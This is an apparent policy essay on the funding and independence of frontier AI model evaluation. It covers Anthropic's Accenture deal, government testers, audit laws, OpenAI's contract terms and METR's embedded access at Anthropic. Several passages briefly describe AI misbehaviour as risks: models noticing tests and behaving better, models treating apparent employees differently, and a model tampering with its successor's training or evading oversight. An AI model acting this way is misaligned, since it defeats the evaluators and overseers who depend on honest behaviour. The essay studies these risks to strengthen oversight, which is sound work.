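On 18 September 2026 Anthropic announced that Accenture would place evaluators inside the company. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the evaluators will evaluate and red-team models, test safeguards, and assess alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years.

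The $2 billion in the headline of Reuters' *Anthropic, Accenture To Invest $2 Billion in AI Model Evaluation* (2026) includes $1 billion from Accenture, the supplier, so the total is not what Anthropic would pay to be evaluated. Both companies' shares are for "building capacity in this area", which could include recruitment, training, computing and secure workspace as well as fees for completed evaluations. Anthropic also wrote that the companies "expect to invest" the money, which is weaker than a binding promise.

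Faculty, the specialist AI business that Accenture finished buying in March (Accenture, 2026), will lead the evaluation. It had more than 400 staff and had already worked on model safety with OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, according to AI Spectrum India's *Accenture to acquire Faculty to scale AI capabilities*. Some of the evaluation under the new agreement may therefore replace or extend work that Anthropic was already buying.

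Accenture presumably expects a return on its $1 billion investment in the service. It could sell evaluations to other developers, or use what it learns about Claude in its consulting business. Its shares rose 7% in extended trading after the announcement, which suggests that investors expected the deal to increase its profits. Those profits could grow even if the evaluators never change any of Anthropic's decisions.

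Accenture has other business with Anthropic. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Accenture is already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Under an earlier partnership, the two companies agreed to invest jointly in a centre inside Accenture that designs new products based on Claude, and Accenture helps its clients adopt the model. An alarming report about Claude could therefore hurt Accenture's sales.

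Accenture could easily survive losing Anthropic's evaluation fees, whereas a small evaluator may depend on one developer for much of its income. Anthropic also argues that Accenture's knowledge of how businesses use AI will improve the evaluations. But Accenture helps sell Claude, and it would lose more if that commercial relationship broke down than if it lost the fees. A consultancy that had no part in selling Claude would not face that problem.

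Anthropic acknowledged that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation. Stanciuc reports that the company thinks pooled or government funding would be better, but says it will pay for the work directly because neither is available. Anthropic therefore sees the agreement as temporary, though its five-year term is long for a temporary arrangement.

The agreement does offer some evidence of decision value, because embedded evaluators can watch a model during training and could raise a problem while there is still time to redesign something. But there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report it, and Anthropic was still working out many of the details when it announced the agreement. The agreement shows that Anthropic is willing to spend a lot to give outsiders an early view, but it doesn't yet show how Anthropic will respond when they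 object.

### Who tests the models in system cards

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a 2026 study presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, covers every evaluation that developers cited in 75 public system cards. For each one, the researchers identified the organisation that carried it out and who funds that organisation. Of the 519 evaluations, 68% were internal, which leaves about 166, or roughly two per system card.

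The study describes the visible group of outside evaluators as small. The same evaluators appear in different developers' system cards, and developers fund some of the organisations that help evaluate their models. A few philanthropic, corporate and government funders also appear repeatedly, and their funding is significantly more concentrated than chance alone would produce.

The comparison with chance is easy to overinterpret. Few foundations care about catastrophic risks from AI, and one that does will probably support several groups working on them, so there is little reason to expect funding to look random. The practical worry is that evaluators who seem independent of one another may rely on the same donor, and several could lose money at once if that donor changed its priorities.

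The 68% also doesn't measure how developers divide their budgets, because an automated test that takes an afternoon and an investigation that takes weeks each count as one evaluation. Outside evaluations make up 32% of the count. Hypothetically, they would account for about 82% of the spending if they cost ten times as much as internal ones on average, and under 5% if they cost a tenth as much.

The study covers only what developers, evaluators and funders disclose. This probably makes developer funding look rarer than it is, since an evaluator that doesn't disclose a fee will seem to have no financial tie to the developer. The study also excludes evaluations that a developer commissioned privately and never cited, which would be some of the best evidence of decision value. It is therefore better evidence about the tests developers choose to publicize than about all the tests they buy.

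### A larger market for product security

Many companies that build products on top of AI models also pay for evaluation and red-teaming, but they worry about different risks. OpenAI (2026) announced in March that it was buying Promptfoo, whose software tests AI applications for security flaws. These include leaks of private data, misuse of the tools an AI agent controls, and prompt injections, which are hostile instructions hidden in material the agent reads. OpenAI planned to build the software into Frontier, its platform for companies that run AI agents as "coworkers". The announcement gave no price.

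According to OpenAI, more than 25% of the Fortune 500, the 500 largest American companies by revenue, trusted Promptfoo's tools. Promptfoo also offers a free open-source version, so it's unclear how many of these companies pay. Even so, the figure suggests that interest in this kind of testing extends far beyond the handful of developers that hire METR or Irregular.

A bank that tests its customer-service agent chooses the tool itself, bears much of the harm if the agent leaks account details, and can fix the problem, for example by restricting which records the agent can open. The test is therefore clearly useful for the bank's decisions. When a developer tests whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon, most of the harm from such a weapon would fall on strangers, and the remedy might be to delay a profitable product. A company could sensibly pay for the bank's kind of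 test and neglect tests for biological weapons risk.

Reports of a booming market for AI security are weak evidence about the demand for frontier risk assessment. Alspach (2026), in *The 10 Hottest AI Security Startups Of 2026 (So Far)*, describes "surging demand" for securing AI applications and agents. The start-ups on that list sell red-teaming, but they also sell governance software and protection for systems already in use, so a sales figure for the whole industry would include much besides evaluation.

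The Promptfoo deal shows that OpenAI expected built-in testing to make its platform more attractive to businesses, which it said have a growing need to document tests for governance and compliance. The deal does not show that OpenAI wanted more outside scrutiny of its own models. It may slightly reduce that scrutiny, because once OpenAI owns Promptfoo, tests of OpenAI models by Promptfoo's staff are no longer third-party evaluations. Customers can still run the tool to check results themselves, and OpenAI promised to continue the open-source project.

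### How much money is involved

The public figures are difficult to compare because they pay for such different things:

| Money | Public figure | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's part of the Accenture agreement | At least $1 billion expected over five years | Building evaluation capacity |
| Accenture's part | At least $1 billion expected over five years | Building evaluation capacity |
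| Investment in Irregular, 2025 | $80 million | Shares in the company |
| Funding for FAR.AI | More than $30 million | Research and events |
| AI Safety Fund grants, 2025 | More than $5 million | Projects by 11 grantees |
| Irregular's revenue, 2025 | "Millions" a year | Work for customers |
| OpenAI's payments to assessors | None | Assessments |
| Free tokens for METR | None | Evaluations, research and engineering |
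| OpenAI's purchase of Promptfoo | None | The whole company |

Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* (2025) describes grants that average a little under half a million dollars per grantee. The grants followed calls for proposals on biosecurity, cybersecurity and the evaluation of AI agents. They are closer to research funding than to payment for testing a particular model.

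Anthropic's expected investment averages $200 million a year. Apart from Accenture's matching sum, every other figure in the table is far smaller. For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, $200 million would be 1% of sales. Irregular's figures suggest much smaller payments. If an evaluator earned $5 million a year in equal parts from four developers, each would pay $1.25 million, or about 0.006% of $20 billion. These percentages are only illustrations, because no public figure gives a developer's total spending on outside evaluation.

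The share of revenue a developer spends on an evaluation affects how much we can infer from the purchase. A developer that spends 0.006% of its revenue hardly needs to ask whether the result will be useful, because it could recover the money from one large customer who found the evaluation reassuring. At 1% of revenue, someone in the company will probably ask what it is getting. For cheap evaluations, the fee may be the smallest part of the cost. A week's delay to a major release or a leak of confidential information could cost the developer much more, so we can learn more from its willingness to accept those risks than from the payment.

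### Prices, renewals and refusals

The figures show that several developers pay for frontier evaluation and that investors expect the business to grow. It is unclear from the figures whether the developers want the findings or want to be able to announce that they were evaluated. More detail about the contracts would help answer that.

Outsiders can't currently compare prices for similar evaluations, but such a comparison would help show what developers are paying for. If developers paid much more for a famous evaluator than for an obscure one with the same skills and the same task, they would seem to be paying for the name. If prices rose mainly with the time and expertise a job required, that would suggest an interest in the findings, though not conclusively, since a thorough evaluation can also be better publicity.

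Some evidence suggests that AI developers rehire outside evaluators. Sequoia lists OpenAI's GPT-4, o3, o4-mini and GPT-5 among the models whose system cards cite Irregular's evaluations, and Brandom adds Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. OpenAI evidently found Irregular's work worth having again. But rehiring is most informative when the evaluator has previously reported something unwelcome, and a list of citations doesn't include the contracts that ended.

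If a developer rehired four evaluators after they reported serious problems, we would still need to know how many evaluators had reported such problems to judge whether it punishes bad news. Four out of five is 80%, which gives little sign of punishment, but four out of sixteen is 25%, which would give other evaluators good reason to worry. Outsiders would probably see only the four rehirings, which look the same in both cases.

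Refusals are even harder to see, because there is no report to publish when a developer denies an evaluator access, or when an evaluator walks away because the developer wants to exclude the most important risk from the scope. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) notes that evaluations happen mainly when frontier companies opt in or ask for them. A system card that names two outside evaluators could come from a developer that approached two and gave both what they asked for, or from one that approached five and rejected the three with the most demanding terms.

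## What governments pay for, and what laws make developers buy

Governments also pay for some outside evaluation, and they have less reason than developers to hope for a good result. Lawmakers and the White House have begun pressing developers to hire auditors. That should create more paid work, but when a company has to buy an audit, the purchase is little evidence of whether it wanted one.

### Public money

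UK AISI says its funding is about £66 million a year. Anthropic expects to spend roughly twice that each year under the Accenture agreement alone, although both figures cover more than testing. AISI also funds outside research through its Challenge Fund, which offered £5 million in grants of up to £200,000 each. Faculty, now part of Accenture, has worked for both AISI and developers, so a government and a company whose models it tests can pay the same supplier.

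The American testers have had less money. In 2024 Congress allowed up to $10 million for the US AI Safety Institute, which the Trump administration renamed CAISI a year later. NIST, its parent agency, reports that CAISI has completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

In 2025 the European Commission's AI Office invited bids for about €9 million of technical help with risks such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. METR has a small contract with the office, which suggests that METR thinks a public customer threatens its independence less than a developer would.

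Public spending on AI testing doesn't prove that the results improve decisions either. Ministers may want to show voters that the government is acting on AI, and an agency that has hired testers will want to keep giving them work.

### What a government can do with a result

A government tester avoids the main conflict of interest in testing that developers pay for. Taxpayers fund it, so it doesn't lose its next contract if it embarrasses a developer. The government also has reason to care about harm to the public, most of which a developer can ignore.

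But a government usually can't fix the model. Suppose a government agency pays for the test in the earlier example, where the developer bears only 5% of the harm from a flaw and would release the model even if it knew about it. If the agency can only report the flaw, the developer ignores the report and the expected cost to society remains $20 million. If the agency can order a fix, the expected cost falls to $5.2 million, so nearly all the test's value to the public comes from the agency's authority. A government without that authority can still act on the results itself, for example by warning hospitals about a new kind of attack or refusing to buy the model for its departments.

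Access is currently mostly voluntary. In May 2026, CAISI signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed, which makes dangerous abilities easier to measure. A tester that depends on this help has a reason to stay on good terms with the developer, even though neither pays the other. A developer that expected a bad result could also decline to take part.

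An executive order of 2 June called for a voluntary framework for evaluating advanced models. In early August, the White House announced that it had finished the framework, but it would not reveal the contents, who had seen them or when companies would start using them (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Only a select group of companies would know the details, and they could choose whether to participate, according to Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). Outsiders therefore can't tell what a model has to do to pass, or whether failing has any consequence.

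Political pressure is also a problem. Axios described the May agreements as a sharp change for an administration that had prioritised rapid innovation without guardrails to beat China. The administration could change course again, and officials who want American companies to win might prefer gentle reports on American models and harsh ones on Chinese models. NIST lists understanding "the state of international AI competition" among the purposes of CAISI's agreements. The British government faces a similar tension because it signed partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025, partly to attract investment, while AISI was testing their models.

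When a government funds testing, officials rather than developers decide whether to pay. If AISI keeps funding tests of a particular danger, that is some evidence that British officials find them useful, but it doesn't show that OpenAI would have paid for them.

### The Illinois audit law

Illinois is the first American state to require third-party audits of frontier AI developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026. It requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 1 January 2028. The Act covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that earned more than $500 million in the previous year, counting affiliates.

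The developer chooses the auditor and may pay it, as long as neither the payment nor its size depends on the result. The auditor must have experience with specialists in frontier model safety, and neither party may have a financial interest in the other. The Act doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear which of today's evaluators would qualify. Accenture's joint product centre with Anthropic, Apollo Research's monitoring tools and METR's free tokens each give the evaluator something to lose, though none of them is a shareholding.

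The auditor mainly checks whether the developer follows its own frontier AI framework, a public document that explains how it manages catastrophic risks. The Act lists the subjects a framework must cover, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but lets the developer set those thresholds. The auditor also assesses the developer's internal controls but does not have to decide whether its models are safe enough to release, so a developer that promises little could get a clean report.

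After an adverse report, the developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy, which it also sends to the state's attorney general and emergency management agency. The audit provisions don't require the developer to follow the auditor's recommendations or hold back a model. But the Act separately requires developers to follow their frameworks, so the attorney general could sue over a breach that the auditor found. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) lists maximum penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

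The developer makes the redactions, which the Act allows for trade secrets, security and legal reasons. The law firm DLA Piper points out in *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) that no state body has an explicit right to see the full report. The attorney general might therefore have to rely on a report redacted by the possible defendant when deciding whether to sue.

The bill's critics doubted that anyone could do the work properly. John Curran, the Republican leader in the state Senate, complained that an early version would let his next-door neighbour act as an auditor, according to CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*. Lawmakers then amended the text to clarify who could be an auditor. A representative of TechNet, an industry group, still objected that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations". That would be more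 of a problem if auditors had to judge whether a framework was adequate than if they had to check whether a company kept its promises, provided the promises are specific.

### A federal bill with licensed verifiers

In July 2026 U.S. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which would go considerably further. It had not become law by the end of September, when a White House document still described such legislation as something that might make sense over time.

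The bill requires large developers to have an annual compliance audit on almost the same terms as in Illinois. The developer picks the auditor, may pay it, and can't tie the payment to the result. A large developer is one that, in the previous three years, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. The bill would therefore cover a heavily funded company before it earned much from customers.

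A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to hire an independent verification organisation. The Department of Commerce would license these verifiers and check that they were independent of the AI industry. Unlike an Illinois auditor, a verifier would judge whether the developer's precautions were adequate, including for models that only its own staff use. The bill counts precautions as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which is much harder to judge than whether a company followed its own policy.

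The verifier would report at least every six months, sending each report to the government and the developer at the same time. A developer therefore could not see a bad report before the government did and then look for a more lenient verifier, as companies could with credit ratings. The developer would have 14 days to tell the verifier how it would respond to any recommended corrections, and the verifier would have another seven days to state whether that response was enough. The government would receive this opinion and could also ask for the unredacted report.

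The developer could still refuse to make a correction. The bill sets fines of up to $1 million a day for failing to hire a verifier, grant it access or answer its reports, but it sets no fine for rejecting a recommendation, though regulations under the bill could add one. If the verifier decided that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend the model's development or use. A serious risk that was not yet imminent might lead only to an unfavourable opinion in a government file.

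The bill also gives verifiers a reason to report problems. A verifier would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate precautions, unless it had identified the weakness and recommended a suitable correction that the developer didn't make. But a licensed verifier would be immune from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, so its licence would be the main thing it could lose. The developer would also still choose its verifier from the licensed firms, and presumably pay it. Proposals for neutral assignment and pooled funding try to remove that choice.

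### California's voluntary scheme

California has considered several audit requirements without adopting one. As of 1 July 2026, SB 813 had passed the state Senate 31 to 7 and was before an Assembly committee. Its companion, AB 1405, which would create a registry of AI auditors, was in the Senate Appropriations Committee. SB 813 would take effect only if AB 1405 became law.

*SB 813* (2026), a bill analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes a new state commission that would write two levels of standards. The lower level would cover compliance with state law, and the higher would reward systems that substantially exceed it. Auditors with enough expertise to apply the higher standard could become independent verification organisations.

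SB 813 would not require any developer to hire an auditor, and it would not set how often audits take place or who pays for them. A company that failed to meet a standard would not be liable for that reason alone. The commission would write procedures for suspending auditors who misrepresented their findings or had conflicts of interest, so the clearest penalties would fall on the auditors. Purchases under SB 813 would be more informative than purchases under the Illinois law, because developers could decline to buy an audit, but it would still be unclear whether a developer wanted the findings or the certificate.

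The committee also lists earlier bills that lost their audit provisions, including the one that became California's 2025 frontier AI transparency law. In a letter about AB 1405, the California Chamber of Commerce and other trade groups called AI auditing "virtually non-existent" and argued that it lacked standards and qualified people. These groups have an interest in avoiding mandates, but if they are right about capacity, a sudden mandate would lead developers to hire whoever could produce a report in time.

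### The White House accord

Pledges of outside testing go back at least to 2023, when seven companies promised the Biden White House security testing "carried out in part by independent experts". O'Brien and Miller reported at the time that the commitments did not specify who would audit the technology.

On 29 September 2026 the White House published an accord with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI, titled "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence" (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, 2026). The companies promised to set up internal controls, have an independent external auditor assess whether the controls work, and create a board committee to consider the auditors' reports. President Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*,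 2026). The task force overseeing it has no statutory authority (Stan, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, 2026).

The accord originally had no dates. In December the companies agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls in place by 31 January 2027. They also aim to hold a board committee meeting by then (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). An auditor could start work a month before the company finishes the standards the auditor is supposed to check. That might be useful if the auditor helped improve the standards, but it would then be partly auditing its own advice. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

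| Measure | Status | Who hires whom | How often | Who pays | After an adverse report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Law; audits begin in 2028 | Large developer hires an auditor | Yearly | Developer | Developer publishes a redacted report; attorney general may sue over a breach |
| FRONTIER Act: compliance audit | Bill of July 2026 | Large developer hires an auditor | Yearly | Developer | Developer publishes a redacted report; fines for a breach |
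| FRONTIER Act: assessment | Bill of July 2026 | Very large developer hires a licensed verifier | At least every six months | Presumably the developer | Developer must respond; Commerce can suspend a model if the danger is imminent |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Bills pending on 1 July 2026 | Nobody has to hire anyone | No set interval | No rule | No automatic penalty for the developer |
| White House accord | Voluntary pledge | Each of six companies hires an auditor | First auditor by 31 December 2026 | Presumably the company | Board committee considers it |

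### What a compelled purchase reveals

Under a well-enforced mandate, developers would buy evaluations whether they were useful or only helped their reputations. The observer in the earlier Bayesian example, who began at even odds, would therefore learn nothing from a purchase.

The larger the penalty for skipping an audit, the less a purchase shows about the audit's value to the developer. Suppose an Illinois audit costs a developer $800,000, including staff time, and skipping it would bring a $1 million fine. The developer would buy the audit even if it saw no other benefit. If the audit cost $3 million, buying it would suggest that the developer saw at least $2 million of other benefit, though much of that could come from avoiding the bad publicity of breaking the law. Under the FRONTIER Act, a year without a verifier could cost $365 million in fines, so even a very expensive purchase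 would not show that the developer saw any other benefit.

Developers could still show that they value outside audits by doing more than the minimum. A developer might ask its auditor to judge whether the framework is adequate, redact very little, or commission audits more than once a year. Starting before 2028 might also have been evidence, but the White House accord has made early purchases harder to interpret, because a company that hires an auditor in December 2026 may be doing so because it promised the president.

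Mandated audits may still be useful, but their value would have to show up in what developers, regulators or customers do with the reports.

### Developers that support mandates

Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill before it passed (Zimmermann, *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*, 2026). NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) describes fierce lobbying against the bill by much of the industry, but not by these two companies. It adds that New York lawmakers removed an audit requirement from their own frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, after months of negotiations that the industry heavily influenced.

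The endorsements suggest that Anthropic and OpenAI don't expect the audits to hurt them much. Both already publish frameworks and work with outside evaluators, so the extra cost should be small for them and could be larger for rivals that do less. They may also prefer a mild law now to a stricter one after an accident. The endorsements are therefore weak evidence that either company expects to learn anything from an audit. Opposition is ambiguous too, since a company might fight a mandate because it thinks audits waste money or because it fears what they would find.

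Anthropic has also asked for stronger rules, which would cost it more. The California committee quotes a June 2026 essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the authorities should be able to block or reverse the release of models that fail safety tests. Anthropic's accompanying proposal would let evaluators publish criticisms of a developer with few restrictions beyond confidentiality.

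A developer that thought evaluations were only for show would take a risk by asking regulators to act on them, though the request has little effect on the developer until a legislature agrees to it. Amodei could also sincerely believe testing protects the public from other companies' models but expect it to change few of Anthropic's own decisions.

### New York City's audits of hiring algorithms

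New York City has enforced a third-party audit requirement for AI since July 2023, although DLA Piper calls the Illinois Act the only AI law in the United States with one. The city's Local Law 144 applies to employers that use automated tools to screen applicants for jobs or employees for promotion. An independent auditor must have checked the tool for bias within the previous year, and the employer must publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool. Employers are legally responsible for the audit and pay for it, though several can rely on one audit that the tool's vendor has commissioned.

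The audit is mostly arithmetic. For each sex and racial or ethnic group, the auditor divides the group's selection rate by the rate of the most-selected group. If a tool advances 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. American employment lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a low one and keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination still apply. Fines for breaking the audit law start at up to $500 per violation and can rise to $1,500.

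For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues had 155 student investigators look for the required documents at 391 employers, much as a job applicant might. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3.3%).

The other employers didn't necessarily break the law. The city's rules cover a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and each employer largely decides for itself whether its tool does. An employer without a published audit might use no such tool, have decided that the law didn't apply, or be ignoring it. Outsiders can't tell which, so Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance".

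Nearly all the audits they found reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been that fair, but employers' discretion could produce the same pattern. Suppose 100 employers use screening tools and 20 of them get ratios below 0.8. If those 20 conclude that the law doesn't cover them and don't publish their audits, every published ratio will be at least 0.8. This resembles evaluator shopping, except that the employer avoids publishing a bad result by leaving the scheme instead of finding a lenient auditor.

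For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf, Kennedy and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners who worked with the law. They found that auditors struggled to get the data they needed, and that people in the field disagreed widely about who counted as a legitimate auditor. Some auditors did little more than calculate the ratios, while others tried to examine the system more broadly. The law left key terms vague, so auditors, vendors and employers worked out among themselves what an audit should be. Groves and colleagues concluded that the law had not created an effective auditing regime.

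Enforcement didn't make up for this. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller's office published a review of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law. The department had looked at 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in about two years. When the comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, operators misdirected three-quarters of them.

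An employer could easily conclude that an audit wasn't worth buying, even if its tool needed one. A fine for skipping the audit was unlikely, and an employer whose tool failed would have published evidence for a discrimination lawsuit against itself. The low number of audits is therefore weak evidence of how useful a well-run audit would have been.

Illinois has avoided part of this problem. Its thresholds for computing power and revenue give developers less room to decide that the law doesn't apply to them, and the attorney general will have only a handful of well-known companies to watch. But developers have another kind of discretion under the Illinois law, because they write the frameworks that auditors will hold them to.

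## What contracts and evaluators' own accounts show about independence

A contract can give a developer even more control over an evaluation than the Illinois law does, because it determines what the evaluator sees and can publish. The terms are also evidence of what the developer wants. A developer that wants only the findings needs secrecy but no public report, while one that wants publicity needs a report it can show people and would like to be able to block an unfavorable one.

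### OpenAI's contract excerpts

In November 2025 OpenAI published what it calls illustrative excerpts from its agreements with organisations that test its models before release. The excerpts use different names for the parties, so they probably come from more than one contract.

One clause lets the evaluator use its own results for research, teaching and academic papers. The evaluator either keeps this right or gets it back from OpenAI under a licence, so OpenAI apparently owns the results in some engagements. The right doesn't cover commercial use, so Apollo Research, which also builds monitoring tools, could write a paper about how a model evaded oversight but might need separate permission to base a product on the same results. These terms stop an evaluator from selling what it learned to a competitor, but they don't by themselves suppress its findings.

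The definition of confidential information is broader than it needs to be to protect secrets. Besides OpenAI's technology, finances and customers, it covers everything the evaluator produces and the terms of the agreement. A finding is confidential as soon as the evaluator makes it, even if it reveals nothing about how OpenAI built the model. The evaluator also can't publish the terms, even if it thinks they are unfair.

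Outputs from unreleased models, including unreleased "versions and snapshots" of a model, are also confidential. Before a launch, this protects a real trade secret. But OpenAI gives some assessors versions with fewer safeguards than the public gets, and results from those versions apparently stay confidential after the launch. Those results are the most likely to show what the model could do if its safeguards failed.

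The clause with the most power to suppress a finding requires the evaluator to get OpenAI's "review and approval in writing" before publishing anything. OpenAI says it reviews drafts for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the clause doesn't limit it to those grounds, set a deadline or require a reason for refusing. A right to delete secrets would have protected them just as well, so the broader veto is useful mainly to a company that might want to block a report for some other reason. But OpenAI's lawyers may simply have preferred the broadest wording.

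Another excerpt restricts evaluators less. Confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets, and researchers can publish non-commercial work on the public version of a model. If OpenAI had shared a fact about GPT-5 under these terms in August 2025, the evaluator would have to keep it confidential until August 2027. The evaluator can also disclose what a law or court order requires, but the excerpts contain no exception for voluntarily warning a regulator.

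Evaluators also promise to use confidential information only in their work for OpenAI. If they found a flaw that Anthropic's models probably shared, they would need permission to warn Anthropic. Such warnings are one of the public benefits of outside evaluation.

A veto can limit what readers learn even from honest reports. Suppose evaluators complete 20 assessments, of which 14 are reassuring and six alarming, and the developer blocks half of the alarming ones. Readers then see 17 reports, 82% of them reassuring, although only 70% of all the assessments were. They can't correct for this without knowing how many reports the developer blocked. The excerpts don't show whether OpenAI has ever refused approval, and an evaluator that was refused might not be free to say so.

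### The case for embedding

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that AI companies must slow down the improvement of their models so that work on preventing risks can catch up. Commercial competition makes this difficult because a company that slows down alone loses ground, and it can't easily tell whether rivals have kept their promises to slow down. Amodei therefore proposed that every frontier company give a team of outside evaluators continuous access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products. Amodei committed Anthropic to doing this whether or not others followed.

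Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) also makes a technical case for embedding, with three reasons why testing a finished model is not enough. A model could do serious damage inside the company long before its release, for instance by tampering with the training of its successor. The risk also depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which a test of the model doesn't cover. Finally, models may detect that they are being tested and behave better than usual.

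Embedding may not solve the last problem. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* reports that Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, found that models change their behaviour depending on who the user appears to be. The effects were small on average, but the models tended to answer AI company employees more cautiously. A model could therefore respond to an evaluator using an employee's account as it would to an employee.

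Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedding evaluators "may not amount to much" if they lack access or resources, or if their findings carry little weight in decisions. Apollo wants developers to make specific safety claims and evaluators to try to verify or falsify them in public. A contract can guarantee access fairly easily, but it is much harder to write one that makes a company take findings seriously.

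### METR inside Anthropic

Anthropic began to carry out the proposal in October 2026. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get employee-like access and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. The team has six members and uses company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

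Akinai (2026), in a Japanese article for Nihon Jiji Shimbun, describes the terms in more detail. The six can use roughly the same internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and Anthropic has encouraged its staff to talk to them as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risks. Anthropic withholds a few kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and the architecture of its models. METR also works with Anthropic's competitors, so a leak of the architecture could be damaging. Anthropic thinks this information rarely matters for judging risk, and it can make exceptions when it does. The six work under an enforceable contract that separates them from the rest of METR, including researchers on other Anthropic projects.

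Anthropic has defined three levels of access for evaluators. At the first, Anthropic chooses what the evaluator sees for a narrow investigation and must approve anything the evaluator publishes, much as in OpenAI's 2025 excerpts. At the second, the evaluator sees more and can publish without approval. Anthropic can still require it to remove information in predefined categories, but the evaluator can say publicly whether it thinks the removal was justified. At the third, the evaluator has the same publication rights and employee-like access. Only METR has this level so far.

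Anthropic has the final say on whether information falls into one of the categories, but METR can always tell the public what access it had.

It is less clear who can end the arrangement. Anthropic emphasises that it admits evaluators voluntarily, and Akinai mentions no notice period and no right for METR to stay. Presumably either side could end it. Expelling METR the week after a damning report would look terrible, which gives the team some protection, but declining to renew a year later would attract much less attention.

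### What Anthropic removed

A developer with a veto over an outside review does not necessarily use it. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) covers part of Anthropic's August 2026 report. The reviewers wrote it for METR under older terms that let Anthropic block the whole review or redact any part of it. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions in response to its comments.

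The review was quite critical. According to Akinai, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models had been low in July, but mainly because the models were not capable enough, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. The reviewers also doubted that Anthropic's methods would reliably have detected a high risk. Anthropic deserves credit for allowing this criticism to be published. But METR published the review on 20 October, five days after Anthropic had announced that METR could publish without its permission, so blocking it then would have been very embarrassing.

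METR had stronger rights in its next big assessment, but more of its text was redacted. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, which is broader than the predefined categories in the October announcement. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose these redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

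Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. This is plausible, because a detailed account of how AI speeds up research would be useful to any competitor. It would also help people judge how worried to be. Alarming evidence about this kind of risk is often commercially sensitive too, so a developer can have an honest reason to remove what readers most need to see.

The access still allowed METR to correct an impression given by Anthropic's public report. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the public and private versions of that report. In the public version, Anthropic reported that AI had sped up its research a good deal but had not yet doubled its pace. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 for one of Anthropic's indicators from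 the private data and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement was accurate, but outsiders could not have known how close the number was to two.

Anthropic's report also considered whether its models had reached an early warning threshold for automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR agreed in both this review and the October one that the risk was low, so neither shows how Anthropic would react if METR concluded that a model was too dangerous to keep using.

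### How OpenAI's terms changed

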